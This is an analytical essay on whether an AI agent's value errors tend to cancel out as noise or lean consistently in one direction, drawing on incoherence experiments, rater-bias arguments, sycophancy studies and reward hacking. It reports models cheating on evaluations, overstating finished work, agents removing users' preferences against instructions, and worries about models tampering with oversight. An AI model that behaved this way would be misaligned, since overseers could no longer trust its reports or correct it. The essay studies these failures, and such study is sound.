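The science questions, at graduate level, came from a test called GPQA, the general-knowledge questions from MMLU and the software bugs from SWE-bench Verified. The questions about AI safety came from a collection known as Model-Written Evals. (Despite the name, the team used the part of the collection that people had written.)

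For the science and general-knowledge questions, the researchers put ten sets of example questions in front of each question and took three answers with each set. The variance therefore includes the effect of the examples as well as chance. For software, they ran each of the 500 repair tasks 30 times, allowing up to 250 messages and one hour per run, and compared which automatic tests passed at the end.

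They also built their own optimiser by training small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate a program that moves step by step down a bowl-shaped surface in four dimensions. The training data was 20,000 recorded runs of that program, each 4,096 steps long. The researchers then ran each trained model on its own for 2,048 steps, from 4,096 starting points, and measured how far from the bottom it ended up.

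As models got larger, their bias fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that a model learns the right target before it learns to reach it reliably. This is the most direct test of their theory because it separates having the right target from being good at reaching it.

This evidence is also limited. The largest of these models had about 5 million parameters, while the language models in the study have billions. The researchers always took a model's most probable output, so a second walk from the same point would have been identical to the first. The variance must therefore come from the different starting points. It measures how the errors differ between situations, not how they differ when an agent gets the same task again.

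### Longer reasoning went with less consistent errors

For every model and task, error-incoherence rose as the model used more words to reason or took more actions. The researchers call this their most robust result, and RobertM accepts that they could have honestly reported it on its own.

Making more mistakes on complex tasks doesn't by itself raise the share of a model's error that comes from variance. One commenter assumed it did, reasoning that mistakes are variance, and so thought the result trivial. But by the formula above, a model that gets a yes-or-no question wrong more often has a *lower* error-incoherence on that question, since the score is $1-p$. The share goes up only if the mistakes are spread over questions that the model sometimes gets right, which needn't have happened.

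A more serious problem is that models reason for longer about harder questions. The accuracy of the Qwen3 models fell as the reasoning got longer, so an apparent effect of length could be an effect of difficulty. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question into a shorter and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent.

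Another critic isn't convinced, because a question can have only one answer that a short argument could make plausible but several that a long argument could. Longer attempts would then scatter more because of how the question is built, whatever model was answering it. The correlation between length and scatter would still hold, but this objection casts doubt on its proposed cause.

Another result in the paper supports the doubt. Users can set how much reasoning these models may do, and raising that limit on the science questions slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. If long reasoning itself caused the incoherence, raising the limit should have increased it. It seems more likely that an unusually long attempt is a sign that the model has already run into trouble. The trustees would then have reason to review a month in which the agent deliberated far more than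 usual, but telling it to be brief wouldn't make its errors more consistent.

### Larger models gave mixed results

Sohl-Dickstein's theory is about intelligence, so it matters whether larger models make less consistent errors. Here the evidence is much weaker.

The team grouped the general-knowledge questions by how long one of the larger Qwen3 models reasoned about them. On the easier groups, larger models made more consistent errors. On the hardest group, bias fell faster than variance as the models grew, so their errors became less consistent. Reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did. Google's Gemma 3 models (1 to 27 billion parameters) showed a similar pattern. According to RobertM, their errors became more consistent with size in four of the five groups of questions and slightly less consistent in the hardest group. The errors of Meta's Llama 3 models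 didn't become less consistent with size, even in the hardest group.

The abstract, however, highlights the "several settings" in which larger models were more incoherent. RobertM calls this selective because in most of the experiments, greater size either made no difference or made errors more consistent. He originally wrote "almost every" experiment but corrected this after a commenter objected. The team member replied that the balance depends on how one weighs the experiments, and that two of the three settings where the team compared systems of different ability showed a robust link between intelligence and incoherence.

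The critic's argument is stronger. One of the two settings is the 2023 opinion survey, and the other is the set of small models that minimize a function step by step. The only setting with real language models gave the mixed result. In the current version of their blog post, Hägele and colleagues themselves describe the relationship as inconsistent.

The team member also defended using small systems in general. Much of recent AI progress rests on trends that researchers measured in toy models and that continued in large ones, and he trusts such trends more than thought experiments about superintelligence. That is reasonable when the trend is steady, but this one changes direction depending on how hard the questions are.

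The change of direction may have an ordinary explanation. Suppose a question is so hard that a small model always gives the same wrong answer, so its error-incoherence is 0. A better model gets the question right half the time, and error-incoherence rises to 0.5. On easier questions, improvement removes the occasional slips first and leaves the few questions that the model always gets wrong, so error-incoherence falls. If this explanation is correct, the rise on hard questions is a stage in learning, and it should reverse once those questions become easy for the models.

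### Unsettled answers about values

The safety questions come closest to value errors, such as whether a model would resist being switched off or accept changes to its training objectives. The researchers repeatedly asked Claude Sonnet 4 one question about disconnection, and it switched between the two answers almost every time. They chose that example because it was among the most variable in the collection.

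The team also removed the answer options and had the models reply to each question 30 times in their own words. A second program turned each reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings got similar numbers, and the team measured how far these lists were from their average. With few exceptions, the spread was greater when the models had reasoned for longer.

Other experiments also support this view. Xie and Alanwar's small models changed many of their verdicts when the researchers changed only how the items were grouped. Hägele and colleagues cite a finding that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning can lower a model's accuracy by up to 12%. If wording and chance can change the values a model expresses, the model may have no fixed values that could bias all its decisions in the same direction.

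But answering a questionnaire is different from deciding on a grant. A model could give different answers about its own disconnection every time and still favour famous applicants in every funding round, a bias the questionnaire didn't test for. The numerical comparison of free replies may also pick up differences in emphasis and phrasing, as well as in position. And because the experiment measures only the spread of replies, it can't show whether the average reply leans in some direction.

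Another criticism is that "incoherence" lumps together failures with different causes. An agent may read an important instruction at the start of a long task and lose track of it by the time it acts. It may never have had the important information, although it could have looked it up or asked. Or it may take everything into account and still choose badly because it weighs things wrongly. Only the last of these is a value error as defined here.

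The critic who drew these distinctions also proposed a way to test them. Researchers could take runs that went wrong and repeat the original instruction just before the decision that caused the failure. If the agent now acts correctly, it had lost track of the instruction. For the remaining failures, they could prompt the agent to look for more information before it acts. Any failures that persist after both changes are value errors. The critic expects lost instructions to account for most of the inconsistency in long runs and real value errors to be rare. No data yet support this prediction, but it would be easy to test. If it is right, most of the noise in long runs does not come from values, and the remaining value errors could still be biased in one direction.

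### Scatter between runs and within a run

The team conceded that they had measured consistency across runs but not correlation within a run. This is the most important objection for long unsupervised runs.

Hägele and colleagues revised their paper and blog post after admitting that the word "coherence" had caused confusion. The abstract they submitted to the ICLR conference has "incoherence" where the revised paper has "error-incoherence". They also narrowed a heading in the blog post from "Scale doesn't imply supercoherence" to the claim that scale doesn't imply more coherent errors. A team member apologised for the first version of the post, which had been written in much more of a hurry than the paper.

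The two kinds of consistency differ greatly when errors add up. The table shows the error-incoherence of the *total* error over a run for the invented agent from before, which has a bias of 0.01 per decision and random errors of 1. In the last column, errors in the same run have a correlation of 0.01.

| Steps | Independent errors | Within-run correlation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 99.5% |
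| 10,000 | 50% | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 99% |

If the errors within a run are independent, the bias comes to dominate as the run goes on, and error-incoherence falls towards zero. If the errors are slightly correlated, error-incoherence stays near 99%, even though their total after 10,000 steps is about ten times as large. An agent whose errors accumulate within each run can therefore have higher error-incoherence than one whose errors are independent, as long as the direction of the errors varies from run to run.

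Hägele and colleagues' most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises as runs get longer. If the errors were harmless noise, the kind that averages out, it should fall. In a simple model that adds up small errors, it can keep rising only if random disturbances persist and build on each other, as they do in a gyroscope whose bias wanders. The comparison with AI runs is loose, because a multiple-choice answer or a software test isn't a sum of small errors, and the longer runs were often on different questions. Still, the result is easier to explain if an early accident affects everything that comes after it than if later errors cancel earlier ones.

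It also limits the commenter's argument that an agent with a randomly chosen goal would keep undoing its own work. That argument holds if the agent picks a new goal each day, but the charity's agent might settle on an odd idea of merit in its first hour, write it into its notes and follow it for the whole month. In another run, it might settle on a different idea. The ideas would look random across many runs, even though the agent would pursue a single idea quite competently in each one.

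Hägele and colleagues make an exception to their forecast for cases where developers reward the wrong thing by mistake. The researchers expect a capable model to pursue that thing consistently, so those errors would be bias.

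## The case that value errors are mostly bias

Other researchers expect a capable agent's value errors to tend in one direction, because the same model makes every decision. A language model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while the model works. If those weights make the charity's agent favour famous applicants, it will favour them on the four-hundredth application as it did on the first.

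A model with fixed weights can still make different errors in different contexts. When Xie and Alanwar regrouped their items, the same weights produced different verdicts. An error recurs only if its trigger recurs, so a tendency to favor famous names will affect many applications, while an odd reaction to one phrase will affect few. The case for bias therefore depends on explaining why training would leave errors tied to common features of the work.

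### Regular errors in human ratings

Developers largely use ratings to teach a model what people value. In the standard method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect catastrophe from advanced AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A capable learner will learn these errors, because a model that accounts for the raters' mistakes predicts their ratings better than a model based only on what they would want on reflection.

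The statistics behind this are simple. Write the rating of an answer $x$ as

$$r(x) = v(x) + g(x) + z,$$

where $v$ is the rating people would give on reflection, $g$ is their regular error and $z$ is a random slip that averages zero. The prediction with the smallest average squared error is the average rating, $v(x) + g(x)$. Collecting more ratings averages out the slips but leaves $g$ untouched. Suppose raters give confident prose five points it doesn't deserve, and their slips have a standard deviation of 10 (invented figures). With 10,000 ratings of such prose, the uncertainty from the slips is only 0.1 points, so the model learns the undeserved five points almost exactly.

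Yudkowsky also gives a reason why this should affect values more than skill. When a model has a wrong belief about the world, its predictions fail and training corrects the belief. An agent that misreads budgets, for example, will eventually contradict a bank statement. But nothing corrects wrong priorities that the raters share, so an agent that overrates fame will get good marks from a rater who does too. If he is right, tests with checkable answers, which supply most of the evidence for noise, understate how biased value errors are.

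*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* is an online dialogue about Yudkowsky's claim. The questioner accepts that ratings are biased but asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic. The respondent agrees that a small error everywhere would be harmless, but argues that in some situations ratings are very far from what people want, and a system that works hard to raise its rating will seek those situations out. Even ordinary ratings can be far off. If someone spends 95% of a day at a theme park standing in queues, the queues may make up only 30% of their memory of the day.

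The questioner in the dialogue isn't fully persuaded, because training rewards a mixture of looking good and being good, and so should produce some real concern for what is good. A huge number of examples might also define a concept like happiness precisely enough to leave no important part of it open. The dialogue doesn't settle this, but even a small constant bias adds up over enough decisions, so a long series of them can go wrong without any single large error.

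### The bias that training leaves behind

Hägele and colleagues, whose experiments supply the main evidence for noise, share part of this worry. They split bias into two parts:

$$b = b_{\text{model}} + b_{\text{spec}}.$$

The model part of the bias is the average gap between what the model does and what its training objective rewards. The specification part is the gap between that objective and what the developers intended. Better training shrinks the model part, along with the variance, but it can't shrink the specification part, because the model is learning what the objective rewards. Where developers have specified the objective badly, the researchers worry that the specification part will come to dominate.

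In an invented example, training cuts both the scatter and the model's own bias to a tenth:

| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Scatter (standard deviation) | 4 | 0.4 |
| Bias from the model | 2 | 0.2 |
| Bias from the specification | 1 | 1 |
| Mean squared error | 25 | 1.6 |
| Error-incoherence | 64% | 10% |

The late model is far better, but nearly all of its remaining error is in the same direction. Training can even create a total bias where there was none. If the model's own bias had started at −1, it would have cancelled the other part of the bias at first, and training would have left a total bias of 0.9.

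The experiments that favoured noise don't test this, because the researchers believe their tasks had no meaningful misspecification. In a science quiz, the answer that earns the reward is also the answer people want. The bias that shrank as their models grew therefore came from the models, not from a misspecified reward.

The argument depends on scatter shrinking towards zero, which nobody has shown for long tasks. Hägele and colleagues doubt that larger models alone will eliminate it. Yudkowsky doubts that the model's contribution to the error will vanish either, because he thinks a system trained on a perfectly specified objective could still pursue something else in new circumstances.

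### Agreeing with the user

Current models make some errors that lean consistently in one direction, such as *sycophancy*, which researchers have studied more than most. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) defines it as inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses a claim, preference or self-assessment that it should have corrected or qualified.

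Raters seem to reward agreement. According to *PARROT* (2025), which presents a sycophancy test, Sharma and colleagues analysed about 15,000 comparisons and estimated that matching the user's beliefs raises an answer's chance of being chosen by about 6%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues studied three sets of human ratings: HH-RLHF, from paid workers playing users; Chatbot Arena, from real users of a public website; and Community Alignment, from raters in five countries. They used an automated grader that matched the majority of human labels in 92% of 299 cases. The gap in the table is how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one.

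| Ratings | Comparisons | Overall gap | Gap when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 18,060 | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | 12,759 | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | 32,891 | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

In all three sets, the two answers were most often equally agreeable. The overall gaps are small and partly legitimate, because raters often preferred agreement where the user was right. The last column tests Yudkowsky's claim most directly, and the results differ between sets. Visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly preferred agreement with invalid moral claims, while the Community Alignment raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. Raters therefore make systematic errors, but the errors differ between groups, so a model's bias will depend on whose ratings the developer used.

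Automated ratings can have the same effect. In one experiment, researchers had a language model turn values such as supportiveness into marking criteria, then trained a small model using those criteria. After 1,000 training steps, criteria that emphasised a value produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than criteria that played it down. This is a small example of specification bias, although the researchers had picked values likely to show it. Values picked at random increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

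Text placed directly before the question had a larger effect. Across 14 models, a matching description of the user in that position raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points. A conversation with a different person also raised it, while a long neutral text lowered it slightly. An agent that keeps notes about its users could therefore become more sycophantic than the same model without notes.

Sycophantic errors consistently favour the user's view. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), every language model tested gave people more considerations for their view than against it. But a bias towards the user's view is different from a bias towards a particular outcome. *PARROT* summarises a study of 11 models and 10,404 queries in which the models affirmed users far more than people did and often endorsed moral claims that contradict each other.

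If the charity's chair loves opera and mentions it in the instructions, the agent may favour opera companies all month. If the chair loved football instead, it would favour football clubs. These errors add up within one charity but partly cancel across many. In the earlier formula, much of sycophancy's effect on the money belongs to the run's quirk $c_r$, even though the tendency to please is a permanent feature of the model.

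### Overstated results and cheating

Agents also make their own work look better than it is. Ryan Greenblatt describes this pattern in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), drawing mostly on long, difficult tasks he gave to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models often stopped early, reported that they had finished, and played down problems.

In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program runs several operations at once. The model wrote new functions but left the program using the old ones, so the existing tests still passed. In its report, it described the leftover code as a deliberate choice. When Greenblatt asked directly whether it had done the conversion, it said it had not.

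That answer suggests a value error rather than a mistake of fact, because the model could give the correct information as soon as someone asked for it. Greenblatt cautions that he often can't tell misplaced priorities from lack of ability. It is clearer that the errors are one-sided, because he almost never saw a model volunteer doubts about its own work. He attributes these errors to training on tasks that are hard to check, where work that only looks complete can earn the reward. In the formula for ratings, this corresponds to a $g$ that favours work that looks good.

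His evidence is his own experience rather than a count, and he says his unusually hard tasks make the problem more common and more visible. On some groups of tasks he saw Opus 4.6 cheat "well over 50%" of the time, but he doesn't know how widely that applies. In the comments under *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an AI company employee who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned" objected to the essay's mood but disputed none of its particular claims.

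System cards, the safety reports companies publish with new models, also give evidence of bias. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than their predecessor to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Zvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) quotes Anthropic's card, which says that Claude Mythos 5.2, "like previous models", overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing biology research. Both companies report errors that make work look better than it is, although overrating a biological idea may only show poor knowledge of the field.

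A model cheats on a task when it exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model it had tested with the same set-up. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post, which makes the unflattering result more credible. OpenAI also acknowledged cases of cheating and fabricated research results in the model's system card, according to R&D World.

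METR wanted to know how long a task could take a person before the model's success rate fell to 50%. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the answer was about 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, and roughly ten times as long if it counted as success. The larger figure is an extrapolation, because the longest of the hundred or so tasks take a person only about a day. Still, so large a gap suggests that cheating decided the outcome of many long tasks.

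UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, citing TechCrunch, reports results from the testing company Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The rate varies almost eightyfold between models, so cheating isn't an unavoidable result of learning from feedback. It presumably depends on what each company rewarded and how hard it worked to remove the loopholes.

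### Whether the lean holds outside the tests

All these tests target a particular failure, so they can make a model's bias look more consistent than it is. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested how much the result depends on wording. They took eleven models' answers to 240 short moral dilemmas, added one line of pushback and asked for the answer again. For comparison, they repeated each exchange without the pushback. The table shows how much the pushback raised the share of changed answers.

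| Model | User states the opposite opinion, fairly confidently | User mildly disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | +38.1 points | +4.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +25.5 points | +4.0 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +13.1 points | +21.7 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +2.9 points | +15.2 points |

Of these four models, GPT-5 mini looks the most sycophantic when tested only with stated opinions, and Haiku 4.5 does when tested with mild disputes. Across the ten models in the main analysis, rankings from the two kinds of pushback had an average correlation of −0.01. Claude Opus 5 didn't change its answer under either kind, no matter how unsure it had been.

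The effects were also about 40 points larger on dilemmas where a model's own repeated answers had been split than on those it answered consistently. But the models answered most of the 240 dilemmas consistently, and those dilemmas contributed about half of the total effect in the three models most influenced by stated opinions. If the charity's agent behaved similarly, any single close call would be more likely to show bias than an obvious decision, but an audit would have to cover the obvious acceptances and rejections too, because there are so many more of them.

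A model that changes its answer after pushback is not always making an error. On arithmetic problems, one model redid the calculation when challenged and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing new working. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, found five ways of measuring sycophancy in the literature and criticized researchers for not checking whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic.

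A rate of inappropriate agreement can't show by itself that a model is biased toward agreement, because it counts errors in only one direction. Suppose an agent wrongly agrees with its user in 12 cases out of 100 and wrongly objects in 10 (invented figures). It makes 22 errors, but the net effect is only 2 extra agreements. Reports of cheating and overclaiming are stronger evidence of bias, because it seems unlikely that an agent would hide its successes as often as its failures.

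Records of ordinary work can be even harder to interpret. According to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn't Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026), the head of Keeper, a matchmaking company, claimed that Claude agents had removed members' skin-tone preferences from its software. An engineering lead had told the agents to keep every preference unless it hurt accuracy. One agent had labelled ethnicity a "protected trait", and over the following month other agents made or repeated similar changes. Keeper estimates that, of the members who had described the looks they wanted, 6.5% lost those preferences entirely. Anthropic denies that Claude secretly sabotages code.

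If the account is accurate, the agents erred in a clear direction by giving more weight to avoiding discrimination than they were instructed to. But nobody independent has verified it. Keeper's head had asked a rival company's model to look for sabotage by Claude, and a leading question like that is likely to bias a sycophantic model's answer. The later agents may also have copied a rule they found in the code. In that case, a single decision spread through the project, and the episode is weak evidence about whether the same weights would produce that decision again.

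### Mistakes, aims and catastrophes

Whether errors are systematically biased also matters for the worst outcomes. Some researchers argue that accidental errors, however numerous, are very unlikely to destroy humanity, because a system would have to get past a series of obstacles to do so and a random error would seldom get it past one. In an invented example, if there were ten safeguards and a random error had a one-in-ten chance of defeating each, the chance of defeating all ten would be one in ten billion. A system that competently pursued a wrong aim would instead look for a way past each safeguard.

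Accidents can still do great damage where software acts quickly and nobody can undo the result. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software deployment caused the trading firm Knight Capital to send unintended orders for about 45 minutes, which effectively ended the company. The argument therefore applies only to harm on the largest scale, where people would have time to resist.

It also requires a system that handles unfamiliar situations very well but pursues the wrong aim in them. An optimist can reply that a system that good at handling new situations would also be good at working out what people want in them. Yudkowsky answers that abilities carry over to new situations better than good values do, because failure corrects a lack of ability but not a wrong aim. A system might understand what people want and still not act on it.

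The leanings researchers have measured so far don't amount to such an aim. Greenblatt attributes the overselling to a mix of habits that did well in training, not to a coherent goal or deliberate sabotage. The Patriot system's clock also drifted steadily in one direction without any aim. But Greenblatt worries that a model that learned to seek apparent success over longer periods might tamper with the evidence people use to judge it, and eventually with their ability to intervene.

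Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raises the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, keeps the estimate at "low". These estimates are overall judgments about the worst case and don't measure how often the models' everyday decisions are biased.

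### Correcting a known bias

Unlike noise, a steady bias is predictable, so people can correct for it. If the trustees know that the agent adds five points for fame, they can subtract five points from every famous applicant or ask the developer to train the preference away. On this view, an error is less worrying the more regular it is.

Some evidence supports this optimism. Greenblatt estimates about a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45% chance that it will almost disappear, on tasks as demanding for future models as his were for Opus. An OpenAI model set METR's record for cheating in June, and a later OpenAI model had the lowest rate in Gray Swan's tests. The tests differ too much to measure the improvement, but the low rate shows that a developer can build a model that rarely cheats in scenarios like Gray Swan's.

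Sycophancy has been more persistent. Researchers have known about it for years, yet *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* finds no significant trend in either direction since 2024. Greenblatt also expects overselling to persist on tasks that are very hard to check, where even experts disagree. If so, the remaining bias will be the part that developers find hardest to measure. Trustees also can't correct for the bias by subtracting an average if the error is 40 points larger in close calls than in clear ones.

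Measuring a bias also requires someone who doesn't share it. Suppose the trustees themselves give famous applicants four points more than they would on reflection. When they compare the agent's scores with their own, they find a bias of one point, although the true figure is five. In general, an auditor with a bias of $a$ who examines an agent with a bias of $m$ will measure

$$m - a.$$

If the agent learned from people like the auditor, $a$ is close to $m$, so the audit finds almost nothing. Auditing more decisions only measures the small difference between $a$ and $m$ more precisely.

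A second group of judges can help, because different people have different biases. A developer who had used only one set of ratings would notice a possible bias from the gap between Chatbot Arena's visitors and the Community Alignment raters on invalid moral claims. But a disagreement between two groups doesn't show which is right. In that comparison, the researchers had a separate judgment that the user's claim was invalid, whereas the trustees have only their own further reflection to judge how much an applicant's fame should count.

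## How random errors can turn into a consistent direction

An auditor who compares the agent's first decisions with the trustees' may find errors in opposite directions that roughly balance, but the agent could still be heavily biased by the end of the month. A third view of how value errors accumulate is that they begin as noise and acquire a direction during the run. This can happen because the agent copies its own mistakes, acts only on the options it rates highest, or keeps rewriting its own notes, or because checks catch one kind of error more often than another.

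### Copying earlier mistakes

On a long task, much of the text a language model continues is its own earlier work. If that work contains mistakes, more mistakes are a likely continuation. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, call this *self-conditioning* and designed a task to isolate it.

In one experiment, models received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and reported the new running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

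Accuracy at individual turns also fell as the conversation went on. Length alone could explain this, so the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and chose what share of them were wrong. They measured accuracy at turn 100, counting a turn as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. After an error-free history, accuracy was lower than at the first turn, which is the effect of length. It fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Three much larger models, with over 200 billion parameters each, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but got worse when the history contained errors. Larger models are better at continuing patterns, which may include patterns of mistakes.

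Reasoning removed the effect. Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering were about as accurate after a history of only wrong answers as after one with no errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that training models to succeed at tasks weakens their tendency to continue the text. These models also drop their earlier reasoning from the conversation and didn't refer back to their earlier answers.

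Asking models to recheck their totals worked less well. Gemma 3 improved at first, but its accuracy collapsed once the rechecking filled its context window. The reasoning models often made new mistakes while checking. Showing a model only its most recent turns helped, but a running total is unusually easy to continue without the earlier history.

The problem may persist even though most current agents reason before they act. The researchers also read failed runs from three more realistic tests and estimated that something like self-conditioning played a part in about 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). In one shopping run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. They warn that judging these cases is subjective. But unlike a model that adds numbers, which can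 ignore its past answers, the charity's agent has a good reason to look back at its own because it should treat similar applicants alike.

The experiment measured how often models made mistakes, which can make a total too high or too low. Errors acquire a direction only if the agent repeats the same kind of mistake. In a hypothetical example, the charity's agent has no preference between famous and obscure applicants. It decides each close call by copying a randomly chosen earlier one, starting with one precedent of each kind. If the first call favours a famous applicant, the precedents favour fame two to one, so the next call has a two-thirds probability of favouring fame.

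Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. Within each run, the share of close calls that go to famous applicants approaches a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0% and 100%. In about half of all runs, the agent gives more than three quarters of the first 400 close calls to one side. If it tossed a coin each time, the share would almost always be between 45% and 55%. In the correlation formula for accumulated errors, this copying corresponds to a within-run correlation of one third.

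A real agent would not copy its past decisions so closely, and even a little independent judgment changes the result. If the agent decides one close call in ten afresh and without bias, the expected share returns slowly towards half, and the total number of decisions must grow about a thousandfold to halve an early lean. If it decides nine in ten afresh, the total only has to about double.

### Choosing the option that looks best

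Suppose an agent scores ten equally good projects, and its scores scatter around the right value without bias. If it picks the project with the highest score, it has probably picked one that it overrated. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and calculated its size. When the options are equally good, the expected overestimate is 0.56 standard deviations of the scoring error with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten.

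Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that doesn't require the options to be equally good. It compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, because the agent picks the highest estimate, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero.

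The overestimate shrinks when the options clearly differ. If three options have true values one standard deviation apart, the agent picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 0.54. If they are three standard deviations apart, it picks the best one 98% of the time and the overestimate falls to 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction, which fixed a simulation error that had made the effect look much smaller in the original paper. Errors shared by all the estimates don't add to the effect, because they leave the ranking unchanged.

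The highest-scoring option can still be a good choice despite this effect. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, stresses that the mistake is taking the winning estimate at face value. In the post's example, someone picks the better-looking branch at each fork of a decision tree and then uses the same estimates to value the whole tree, which produces a value that is systematically too high.

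These overestimates add up when an agent makes a long plan. Suppose a plan involves 20 separate choices, each among ten equally good options, and the agent misjudges each option's benefit by about £1,000 at random. The agent will overestimate the plan's total benefit by about £30,800, give or take £2,600. Trustees who read such plans would find the agent consistently overoptimistic, although none of its individual estimates was biased.

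The same thing happens when the agent misjudges how much harm an option does. If it considers ten ways of meeting a deadline and weighs their benefits against their harms, it will tend to choose one whose harm it has underestimated. Its actions can therefore lean towards harm even when its judgments of harm are right on average. Considering more options makes this worse, though each added option makes less difference than the last.

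Selection can also favour one group over another when the agent is less sure about one of them. Suppose all applicants deserve a score of 50 and the pass mark is 60. The agent's scores have a standard deviation of 5 for famous applicants, who have long records, and 10 for obscure ones. About 2.3% of the famous applicants pass by luck, compared with 15.9% of the obscure ones. If they all deserve 70, the advantage reverses, and 97.7% of the famous applicants pass but only 84.1% of the obscure ones. In both cases, the errors average zero for each group, but the agent still consistently funds one group at a higher rate.

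Smith and Winkler recommend moving each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and moving noisier estimates further. For example, if the scores that applicants deserve average 50 with a standard deviation of 10, a score of 70 should become 66 for a famous applicant and 60 for an obscure one, whose score is noisier. Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities come from. A charity estimating costs might get them from past grants, but it has no such record of how much weight fame or privacy deserves.

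### Checks that miss one kind of error

An agent can ask an applicant for unnecessary references or waive references it should have requested. An unnecessary request slows the work down and may lead the applicant to complain, while a waiver speeds the work up, so nobody has much reason to look into it.

Suppose that in a month the agent makes 100 errors that slow the work and 100 that speed it up, and checks catch 90% of the first kind but only 50% of the second (these figures are invented). That leaves 10 uncaught errors that slow the work and 50 that speed it up. The uncaught errors are five times as likely to speed up the work as to slow it, even though the agent had no tendency to hurry.

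Removing 140 of the 200 errors is a success if each error does its harm separately. But if the two kinds offset each other, the checks have turned a balance of zero into an excess of 40. Even if each of the 200 errors had fallen on one side or the other at random, the typical excess without checks would have been only about 14. With fewer than about 20 errors in total, the checks would have reduced the typical excess, because chance imbalances are larger relative to the total when there are few errors.

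Better checks don't necessarily restore the balance, because the ratio depends on the errors they miss. If they catch 98% of slow errors and 90% of fast ones, they miss 2% and 10%, which is still a ratio of one to five. Repeating the checks can make the ratio worse. If a second, independent check catches the same shares of what is left, 1 slow error remains for every 25 fast ones. If the second check misses the same errors as the first, it changes little.

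Training resembles a long series of such checks, discouraging the mistakes that graders notice and leaving the ones they miss. Even if a model's random variations in behaviour were perfectly balanced at the start, those that survived would lean towards whatever the graders overlook. This requires only that graders miss an error, whereas Yudkowsky's argument about human ratings requires them to reward it.

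The direction depends on which errors inspectors look for. If they search mainly for skipped safeguards, the errors that remain would lean towards excessive caution. The charity could find out which kind of error its inspectors tend to miss by planting known errors of both kinds in the agent's work and counting how many of each they find.

### Rewriting its own notes

When an agent works from its own summaries and later summarises them again, its notes can lose words such as "usually", which is how a mild preference could grow stronger in the earlier example. If each rewriting has a 2% chance of dropping each such word, comparing one summary with its source will seldom reveal a problem, but only about 36% of those words will be left after 50 rewritings.

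Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, studied such chains in language models. They gave a model a human-written text and an instruction to rephrase it, take inspiration from it or continue it. They then passed the output to a fresh copy of the same model with the same instruction, and so on for 50 steps. They tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on 20 starting texts, running each combination of model, text and instruction five times. At every step, software measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was.

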